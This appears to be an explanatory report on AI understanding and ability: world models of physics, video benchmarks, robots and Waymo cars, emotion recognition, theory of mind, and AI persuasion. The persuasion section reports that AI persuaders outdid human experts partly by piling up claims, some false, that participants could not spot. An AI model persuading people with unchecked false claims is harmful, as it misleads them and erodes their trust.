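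In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's laws, which explain those orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² measures how well predictions fit the data, and 1 is a perfect fit).

They then trained the network further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets in our own solar system, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. They got a different formula for each sample. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), does not include distance at all. When they applied the same search to a simple comparison model that received the true masses,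 positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

#### What the network learned instead

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that part of the problem was the format of the data. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given the original network a separate symbol for each bin instead of numerical coordinates, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it could not measure distance accurately and had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

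Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with a little random noise to make the networks more robust. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use 100, its activations contained an almost exact description of the ellipse, including its length and width, which is something like Kepler's model. When it could use only two, its activations contained an almost exact value for the gravitational force, which is something like Newton's model.

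Two positions are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two positions together give the planet's velocity. The current position gives its distance from the sun, and therefore the force and the acceleration.

The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, not because it had learned a deeper theory. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient. They speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of motion. The Keplerian network also had a world model, since planets do move in ellipses, but that model applied less widely. An ellipse does not help predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine halfway round.

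Large language models have an advantage over these networks because Newton's law appears many times in their training text. The 2025 study also tested three of them: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without explaining what the ten numbers were. The models had to fill in the numbers for the other moments, and most of their answers were poor. Training on text that contains the law was evidently not enough for them to recognise where it applied. But the test was small and had no human baseline, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

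### Physics on video

Most everyday knowledge of physics has nothing to do with equations. People expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to come out at the other end, and would be astonished if it came out as a cube. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests for this kind of intuitive physics with computer-generated videos of possible and impossible events. It covers four principles:

- permanence: objects continue to exist when they are out of sight
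- immutability: they do not change their properties for no reason
- continuity: they do not jump from one place to another
- solidity: they do not pass through each other

The method comes from research on young children, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. A system has to tell possible events from impossible ones, so guessing scores 50%. People were almost perfect in the original tests, while most models scored around 50%. The models showed basic visual understanding, so the difficulty seems to have been with the physics.

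#### Generated video

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora provide another way to test a world model, because they learn by predicting how a video continues. Supporters argue that this forces the models to learn physics, because a model can't predict the next frame of someone pouring juice into water unless it has learned how liquids mix. Sceptics reply that a model can copy common patterns from its training videos. They add that a model that only watches has a much harder time separating causes from coincidences than a child who can push a tower of blocks to see what happens.

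*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test this. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, including some that a model was unlikely to have seen, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They gave each model the opening of a video, or a single frame from it, and compared the five seconds it generated next with what really happened.

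The comparison mostly concerns where and when things move. For example, one measure divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If each video has movement in 100 squares of a grid and 50 of those squares are shared, the score is 50/150, or about 33%. A realistic-looking video in which the dominoes fall straight through the duck would have movement in the wrong places and lose points.

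Physics-IQ sets a score of 100% at the similarity between two real takes of each event. It has no human baseline, since people cannot produce video from their heads. The best model in the first round scored 29.5%. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

#### The 2026 corrections

Some of the low scores were due to flaws in the benchmark. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 videos used for scoring and found unclear or incorrect instructions for 69 of them and movement unrelated to the physics being tested in 59. In one test, the correct video showed a rubber duck sitting on a table, but the model Wan 2.2 added a hand reaching in and touching the duck. It lost points for this, even though the hand didn't violate any law of physics. The new instructions specify that nothing else enters the scene.

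Rädsch and colleagues retested six newer models with clearer instructions, cleaned-up footage and a revised scoring formula. The ranking changed considerably, with Wan 2.2 falling from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo-1.5. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 came fourth, Sora 2 fifth and P-Video last. The new formula alone raised every model's score, so scoring above the original 29.5% on the corrected test would not by itself show that video models have improved at physics. The changes also leave some doubt about how weak the link between realism and physics is. But even a few convincing videos of impossible events show that realistic output does not guarantee correct physics.

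The same caution applies to interactive world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generate a scene that a user can move around in and act on. This addresses part of the objection about passive watching, because the user's actions have visible effects. It also allows better tests, which a scene could fail even if it looks right at first. A user can turn away from a vase and back again to see if it is still there, or push a full box and an empty one to see if they move differently.

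### Is prediction enough for understanding?

Many critics would deny that a system understood the world even if it passed all these tests, because its words and symbols would not be grounded, or connected to the things they stand for. Someone learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would find each word explained by other Chinese words, and could learn how thousands of them relate without learning what any of them means. Melanie Mitchell makes a version of this objection when she says that AI lacks a grounding in the real world.

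According to Beckmann and colleagues, the taxi network meets two conditions that philosophers have proposed for representing the world: its internal map has the same structure as the real streets, and it uses that map to choose its moves. But the network has never encountered a street, and its activations would fit a system of water pipes with the same layout equally well, so a critic can fairly ask what makes those activations a map of Manhattan.

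One answer is that the network was trained on data from Manhattan and its directions work there. People usually judge each other's understanding by performance too. A physics teacher cannot inspect a student's experience of gravity, so she sets an unfamiliar problem and looks at the student's working. People also understand many things they have never experienced. An astronomer can understand black holes, and someone blind from birth can know a great deal about colour.

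The critic can reply that the astronomer has felt weight and the blind person has touched coloured objects, so both can build on other experiences, while a model trained only on text has nothing comparable. Images, sound and video give newer models a closer connection to the world, and some researchers, including Yann LeCun, think learning from the physical world is essential. Part of the disagreement is about whether "understanding" should require experience.

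If we judge understanding by what a system can do, the claim that AI has none is too strong. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network both built internal models of their small worlds and used them. But by the same standard, understanding must also hold up when circumstances change, so a network that can no longer navigate after a few detours has only a limited understanding of Manhattan. The evidence on large current models is too indirect to show how far their understanding extends.

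## How well does AI act in the physical world?

On 22 November 2026, two days after Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that he named no model and gave no evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied the same day, calling it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do untrained, "and let's not talk about cats", and that machines still could not drive without restrictions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.

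LeCun has argued this way for years. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*, an article from April 2024, he said that AI smarter than humans would be able to learn to drive in under a day. He also called language models "a distraction, a dead end" on the way to human-level intelligence. Put together, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.
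2. Companies have billions of hours of driving data, yet no machine can drive everywhere that people can.
3. No robot can match the everyday physical skills of a child or a cat.
4. If a machine has far more data than a person and still does worse, its way of learning lacks something basic.
5. Current AI methods therefore lack something basic, however well they do at mathematics.

Driving records and robot trials can show how far machines have got, but it is harder to tell from them whether slow progress means the methods lack something basic. Robots might also do badly because their hands are clumsy or because they have had too little of the right data.

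### Why sensory data are harder to predict than text

A language model picks its next word from a fixed list, typically around 100,000 words and parts of words, and can give each a probability. No such list exists for the next image from a camera. A picture with a million pixels contains three million colour values, and nearly all of them change a little when the camera moves.

Most of these changes, such as the flicker of leaves in the wind, are impossible to predict and don't matter, but a few matter a great deal. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb might step into the road or stay where she is. If developers train a network to minimise the average difference between its predicted image and the real one, its best prediction is a blend of the two futures, with a faint pedestrian in both places. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one plausible future, but a self-driving car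 has to prepare for both. LeCun prefers a model that predicts only the useful features of the next moment, such as whether someone is about to cross, and ignores the leaves.

Text also needs less filtering, because a writer has already chosen what is worth mentioning. The internet holds far more text than records of physical action, and even a video of someone opening a jar does not show how hard her fingers pressed.

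### Driverless cars

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car drives itself without needing a human ready to take over, but only under set conditions, such as on certain roads in one city. A level 5 car could drive itself in any place and conditions that a competent human driver could manage. LeCun is right that no level 5 car exists.

Level 4 cars are now a common sight in some American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a taxi service with no human driver in the car or at remote controls, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues class as level 4 in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. It has carried paying passengers in 13 metropolitan areas since 1 September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports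 from regulators' data that Waymo's cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, a state record. Nearly half the miles they now drive there are without a passenger. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts the company's total at about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter.

Waymo's robotaxis still operate only within set boundaries, whereas a newly licensed teenager in Nashville can drive well beyond the city. In October, Waymo extended its boundaries in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville, by a total of nearly 250 square miles, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

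#### Are they safer than human drivers?

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. Its figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 and include crashes that were someone else's fault. The totals in the first two rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
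|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

Waymo produced these figures itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may vary between cities, but even without this correction, Waymo's cars would have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rate of serious crashes,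 which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The comparison leaves more doubt about where the cars can drive safely. The human figures exclude freeways, and Quartz reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The mileage comes from five areas that Waymo entered before its newest markets, so it provides little evidence of how safely the cars drive in Denver's snow. Because there were only about three serious crashes, a few more would also noticeably change the 95% reduction.

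Even so, the evidence is strong enough to change what LeCun's driving example shows. Within its boundaries, Waymo's system has far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, and teenagers crash more often than average. People are still more flexible and need less practice.

Waymo's system only drives, so it is narrow in the same sense as Deep Blue, and its success doesn't show that AI is general either. Robots that run on general-purpose models are a better test of whether broad ability extends to physical work.

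### From instructions to movement

Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces commands for the robot's motors. Developers can build one from a language model that already understands images. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* describes the first Gemini Robotics model as Gemini 2.0 with physical movement added as a new kind of output.

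Such a model learns largely from demonstrations, which pair what the robot's cameras recorded with how its joints moved. Training makes the model better at producing the right movement for a given view and instruction. When it controls a robot, it commands a small movement, processes the new images and commands another. Demonstrations are slow to collect, so developers also use simulation. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that Google's language model Gemini 4 Argon generated thousands of simulated trials from camera recordings of a real scene.

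Google DeepMind uses a second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to plan longer jobs. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot must walk to a table, pick up the can, carry it to the shelves and put it in the right place. The planning model works out these steps, passes them to the action model and watches the result, so that the robot can try again if a step fails. This model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

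#### On the factory floor

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduces it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The most impressive result comes from two working Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required. The company reported a 96% success rate and called the trial a pilot, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

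Picking loose parts out of a bin is harder than repeating a fixed movement, because every bracket lies at a different angle. But the robots did one job in a setting built for it, after a few weeks of extra training. If each bracket counted as an attempt, a robot with a 96% success rate would get about 20 wrong in a shift of 500 brackets. To judge that error rate, Mercedes-Benz would need to know how often its own workers make mistakes at the same station, and how fast they work.

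Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who heads the company's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy at particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones. This trade-off matters for judging generality because a good human worker gives up little of one to get the other.

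#### Household tasks

Robots do much worse at ordinary household tasks. In Google DeepMind's July tests of Gemini Robotics 2, an Apollo 2 robot with five-fingered hands sealed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and screwed in a light bulb in 36%. It used a dustpan successfully in 32%, according to gmagazine. The joints in each hand can move in 22 independent ways.

A much simpler two-fingered gripper on another robot reached 89.6% on tasks that required inserting an object precisely, and 74.2% on general picking and placing. The tasks differ, so the hands can't be compared directly from these figures, but extra fingers do give the model more movements to coordinate. *Gemini Robotics 2*, an analysis of the results by the software company eesel AI, adds that screwing in a bulb is harder than unscrewing one because the robot must keep the bulb aligned while turning it.

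Google DeepMind says version 2.5 succeeds 30–100% more often than before, depending on the task. If this improvement applied to the light bulb, the robot would now succeed in between 47% and 72% of attempts. An eight-year-old who has seen it done once would probably be more reliable. The company says its robots still need to become faster and more precise to reach human-level dexterity.

Someone else's home would be harder still, because it may have unusual drawer handles, poor light or a dog in the way. LeCun's claim about robots and children is therefore much better supported than his claim about cars.

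### Seventeen years of practice

One user on X replied to LeCun that "technically the 17 year old had 17 years of training". A teenager who starts learning to drive has already spent years judging distances, avoiding moving objects and guessing what other people will do. She has ridden in cars and crossed roads, and she knows that a child may follow a ball into the street. Her 20 hours of practice mainly teach her to use this knowledge in a car.

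LeCun's own figures support part of this reply, because by his estimate a young child does not learn from a small amount of data. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* reports his estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 100 terabytes of visual information. He compares this with about 60 terabytes of text for a typical large language model, to show how much more there is to learn from the physical world than from text.

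The gap remains even after counting those years. A 17-year-old has been awake for perhaps 90,000 hours. LeCun speaks of billions of hours of driving video, and even one billion is more than 10,000 times as long. Much of that video is repetitive, and a network can only watch it. But most of the teenager's experience was not about driving. She can apply what she learned in playgrounds and kitchens to a car, and LeCun is asking why machines cannot do the same.

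Robots may be starting to learn unfamiliar controls with a little practice after long general training, as a teenager does when learning to drive. Parada says that the small version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. This is a company's claim, however, and adapting to a new body falls well short of learning to drive from general experience.

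Evolution may also explain the gap. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to get computers to do well on intelligence tests than to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He suggested that animals evolved these skills over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. A cat inherits much of its agility, so that agility is weak evidence that it learns better than a machine does.

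LeCun's argument shows that people gain much more physical skill from general experience than today's machines do. But robots have improved quickly using current methods, so the argument doesn't establish that those methods can't go further. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether more and better data would be enough for machines to match people, or whether they need a different way of learning.

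### Does general intelligence need a body?

LeCun was answering Musk's claim about superintelligence. A machine that was better than people at everything would also have to be better at sealing bags, so his examples are a fair objection. General AI is a different standard. Some definitions of it, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out motor skills, so a robot that drops a light bulb could still meet them. Leaving out motor skills is reasonable, since someone who is paralysed from the neck down loses no general intelligence. Parada also treats physical skill as a separate goal when she writes of "AGI in the physical world".

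Physical failures can still reveal cognitive ones. A robot may fail to close a bag because its fingers slip, or because its model has misjudged where the opening is. To find out which, researchers could have a person operate the same robotic hands remotely. If she closed the bag easily, the hands would not be the cause. They could also have the model watch through a camera and direct a person's hands. If the person failed because of bad instructions, the problem would be in the model's perception or planning, which a cognitive definition covers.

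In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, which involves no movement, Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches a video of a task and sorts each frame into one of five stages, from barely begun to nearly complete. It was right 57.4% of the time, according to gmagazine. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the stages were equally common, so the model clearly follows some of what it sees. But judging how far a task has progressed is part of understanding it, so a weakness there would count against general intelligence even in a system with no body.

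OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so whether AGI needs physical skills under that definition depends on how much of that work is physical. A system that could do every desk job but could not clean a hotel room might qualify if "most" is measured in wages but fail if it is measured in hours worked.

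## Can AI read what people feel and want?

People often run complaints such as Steve Wozniak's about missed intent and Julie Weeds's about missing empathy together into one claim, that AI cannot read people. The claim covers at least four abilities:

- recognising an emotion from someone's face, voice or words
- knowing what a person in a described situation would probably feel
- working out what a person believes or intends, which is theory of mind
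- feeling emotion oneself

None of the first three obviously requires the fourth. A nurse can see that a patient is frightened without being frightened, and a con artist may understand a victim's hopes while feeling nothing for her. The first three can also occur separately. Someone who is bad at reading facial expressions may still know how a person feels on receiving a redundancy notice.

### Recognising emotion in a face

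Most emotion-recognition software uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Developers collect thousands of photographs of faces and pay people to label each one with a word from a short list, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. For each photograph, a neural network assigns a probability to every word on the list. If the label is "anger" and the network gave anger a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, and the developers then test it on new photographs. The same method works for voice recordings and written messages.

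An emotion classifier can be trained and tested on photographs without anyone finding out what the people in them felt. If it has 95% accuracy, its labels match the labellers' 95% of the time, so it can recognise anger only as well as they can.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested what they call the common view, that people scowl when angry, smile when happy, frown when sad and so on, reliably enough for an observer to infer their feelings from their faces. Technology companies had built products on this view. Microsoft, for example, said on its website that its software detected emotions that people everywhere communicate with particular expressions.

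The evidence only weakly supports the common view. Barrett and colleagues report an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. Field studies found something similar. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled in the way that supposedly reveals genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

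A second problem is that people can make the same face without feeling the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Lisa Feldman Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating. Most studies do not report how often people scowl when they are not angry, but an invented example shows why it matters. Suppose an office camera records 1,000 moments, and the workers are angry in 100 of them. If they scowl in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others, the camera would record 25 angry scowls and 45 other scowls. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be correct for about 36% of them, and would miss 75 of the 100 angry moments.

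People can also hide their feelings. In one experiment, researchers gave preschool children a beautifully wrapped present containing something like a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult, but many looked at the floor and slumped their shoulders. A classifier using only images of their mouths and cheeks would have labeled them happy.

#### Why the labels are doubtful

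Labellers agree with each other partly because they choose from a short list of words. When researchers show a scowl and offer six emotions, most people choose "anger" because nothing else on the list fits better. They cannot answer that the person is confused or in pain. When given other options, participants have called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" and wide-eyed faces "hopeful". Barrett and colleagues conclude that short lists inflate agreement.

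Posed photographs make the problem worse. People make the expected face much more often when researchers ask them to pose an emotion than when they actually feel it. A classifier trained on posed photographs therefore learns what people think anger looks like.

Stereotypes about facial expressions also vary between cultures. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a sign of threat and anger. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania and suggests that people learn from their culture what facial movements mean.

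Even skilled actors do not produce one face per emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive expressions. A separate group of people judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenarios.

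#### Adding the rest of the scene

Faces still convey information about emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of people in North America, Europe and Japan, identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The researchers trained a network to measure facial movements instead of naming emotions. It tracked 31 muscle movements and five other actions, such as putting a hand over the face, in 45,231 videos of people's reactions. This describes expressions in more detail than one word per photograph. However, the researchers averaged each movement over the whole video, which would have lost much of the meaning of a smile that disappeared halfway through.

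Barrett and colleagues expected more progress from combining many weak clues, such as posture, tone of voice and what has just happened. Multimodal models, which accept images and often sound or video along with text, make this much easier to attempt. A user can show one of these models the whole scene, including the wrapping paper and the broken sunglasses, and ask how the child feels.

Claims about how well AI recognises emotions still need care. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) write in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* that automatic emotion recognition from video, sound and text now matches human accuracy, even with natural recordings. The article they cite for this dates from 2018, a year before Barrett's review, and matching human accuracy may only mean agreeing with human labels. A better test would use pairs of short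 videos that show the same smile in different situations, such as a child opening a present she has wanted for months and the same child opening the sunglasses. A system that relied only on the face would give the same answer to both. The researchers could also ask each child afterwards what she had felt, although such reports are imperfect too.

### Why the EU restricts emotion recognition

European law reflects these scientific doubts. Article 5 of the EU AI Act (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*) prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). It exempts systems with a medical or safety purpose, and the Act's explanatory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives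 therapeutic use as an example.

The Act gives both scientific and social reasons. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) quotes Recital 44, one of the law's numbered introductory explanations, which cites the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues list the same three shortcomings in almost the same words. The law firm Freshfields adds that the ban aims to prevent discrimination and intrusion where one side has much more power than the other. For example, an employee cannot easily refuse a manager who wants to film her face all day.

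The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition is fairly narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that it applies only when someone supplies or uses an AI system that infers emotions in a workplace or educational setting without a medical or safety purpose. A call centre that scored its staff on how cheerful they sounded would probably break the rule, but a museum that filmed visitors to see which paintings they enjoyed would not. Technology's Legal Edge notes that emotion recognition outside the prohibited settings can still count as high-risk, which brings strict requirements.

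The law adds little evidence about what AI can do beyond the research behind it. The concern about power behind the law would apply even if AI could read emotions perfectly, and arguably more so, because employees could not keep their feelings private.

### Knowing what someone would feel

The programs described so far are narrow systems trained to label emotions. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* contrasts them with general language models, which may acquire emotional competence as a by-product of learning from text. Novels, advice columns and arguments on internet forums describe what people felt and why.

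Schlegel and her co-authors tested this knowledge with five standard tests of emotional intelligence. One question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The expected answer is relief. Other questions describe a distressed colleague and ask what to do. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave each test ten times to each of six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The human scores come from earlier studies in which psychologists had checked the tests, and the scores expected from guessing are calculated from the number of answer choices.

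| Test | What it asks | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | The most effective action for someone in distress | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Which emotion a situation causes, or what caused an emotion | About 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone is feeling | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | What you would think when upset at work | 50% | 56% | 86% |
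| GECo Management | What you would do when someone else at work is upset | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Even the weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

The human scores are not a strong baseline. They come mostly from university students in their early twenties, plus some university staff and 180 online workers. The two GECo tests also ask people what they themselves would think or do. Someone who knows that brooding over an unfair boss does no good may truthfully answer that she would brood, and lose points. This could help explain why people did hardly better than guessing on GECo Regulation, where choosing one helpful and one unhelpful thought earns half marks. Models have no such habits, so they don't lose points this way. The comparison is fairer on the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, which ask about someone else's feelings. The models led by 18 points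 on each.

Memorised answers could also have helped the models, because the questions for the STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are available online. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the models did best on GECo Regulation, whose copyrighted questions Schlegel and colleagues could not reprint.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests. Human raters found that 88% of its scenarios did not closely resemble any of the originals. In trials with 467 people, the new tests were about as hard as the old ones overall, with average scores of 63% on the new and 62% on the old. Scores on individual tests differed much more. People scored 93% on the new STEM and 69% on a short version of the original, but only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original. Very few people chose the official answer to some questions on the new GEMOK-Blends.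 ChatGPT-4 may have written subtle questions, or it may have been wrong about the emotions.

The original tests have the same ambiguity. Their correct answers come from experts or psychological theories, so a model trained on a lot of psychology has an advantage in matching them. Schlegel and her co-authors also point out that the tests were developed in Australia and Switzerland, and that a response that works well there may be wrong elsewhere.

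A more serious limitation is that the question's writer has already done much of the observing. In one GEMOK-Blends scenario, Rachel is at a concert with friends. Her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment could last forever. At a real concert, a friend beside her would have to notice her closed eyes and work out whether she was happy or feeling faint.

Newer models have since replaced all six, so the claim that AI lacks knowledge of human emotion is out of date, at least for situations described in words and involving Western people.

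### Working out what someone believes

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task. Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate", and she cannot see inside. She reads the label. What does she think is in the bag?

The answer is chocolate. To get it right, the reader has to separate what is in the bag from what Sam has been able to learn about it. Very young children tend to answer popcorn, because they know popcorn is there.

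Now suppose the bag is made of clear plastic. Sam can see the popcorn despite the label, so the right answer is popcorn. The answer would also be popcorn if she had filled the bag herself. Tomer Ullman tested small changes like these in a 2023 preprint and found that GPT-3.5 often still answered chocolate. It had apparently learned how such stories usually end without working out what Sam could see. Schlegel and colleagues cite Ullman's work as a reason to doubt that models can handle less orderly emotional situations.

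Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that newer language models solved more false-belief tasks than older ones, and he suggested that theory of mind may develop as a by-product of better language skills. Another 2024 study compared models with people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. Schlegel and her co-authors count it among the evidence that models do at least as well as many people.

These results are too old to settle what current models can do. GPT-3.5's mistakes should not count against systems released three years later, and Kosinski's results do not show that today's models would pass every altered version. Ullman's method is still useful. A high score on well-known stories means little if a model fails once the bag is made of clear plastic, so a good test would pair every story with a version in which one small detail reverses the correct answer. Researchers should also be careful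 about drawing conclusions from a single failure, since a language model, like the taxi network, could represent Sam's belief correctly and still lose track of it.

Such stories also include every relevant fact, whereas in a conversation a system has to infer what the other person believes from a few remarks, some of them misleading. Two recent sets of evidence from live interaction suggest very different conclusions about how well AI does this.

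### Persuading people in conversation

Persuasion seems to require reading people. A good political canvasser notices that a voter cares more about her son's rent than about national house-building targets, and talks about the rent. If AI were very bad at reading people, it should be less persuasive than professionals.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) bases that finding on four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in rating with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

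| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

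In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

The AI's advantage seems to have had little to do with reading people. In the policy debates, the researchers told every model to use the same strategy of providing information. The models wrote an average of 294 words per message, with a delay of less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89%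 of the variation in persuasiveness. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

Reading people may matter less to persuasion than it seems. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

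A tie with coached champions is still impressive, and participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. But that rating should be interpreted cautiously, because people in the policy debates felt less understood when the AI had to be brief. Some of the feeling of being understood probably came from the length of its replies.

This was not a Turing test either, because the researchers never asked participants whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine. The setting favoured AI in some respects. The conversations were between strangers and in text, so the human persuaders could not see a face or hear a tone of voice, as a canvasser on a doorstep can. They also could not paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments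 again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Misjudging what users want

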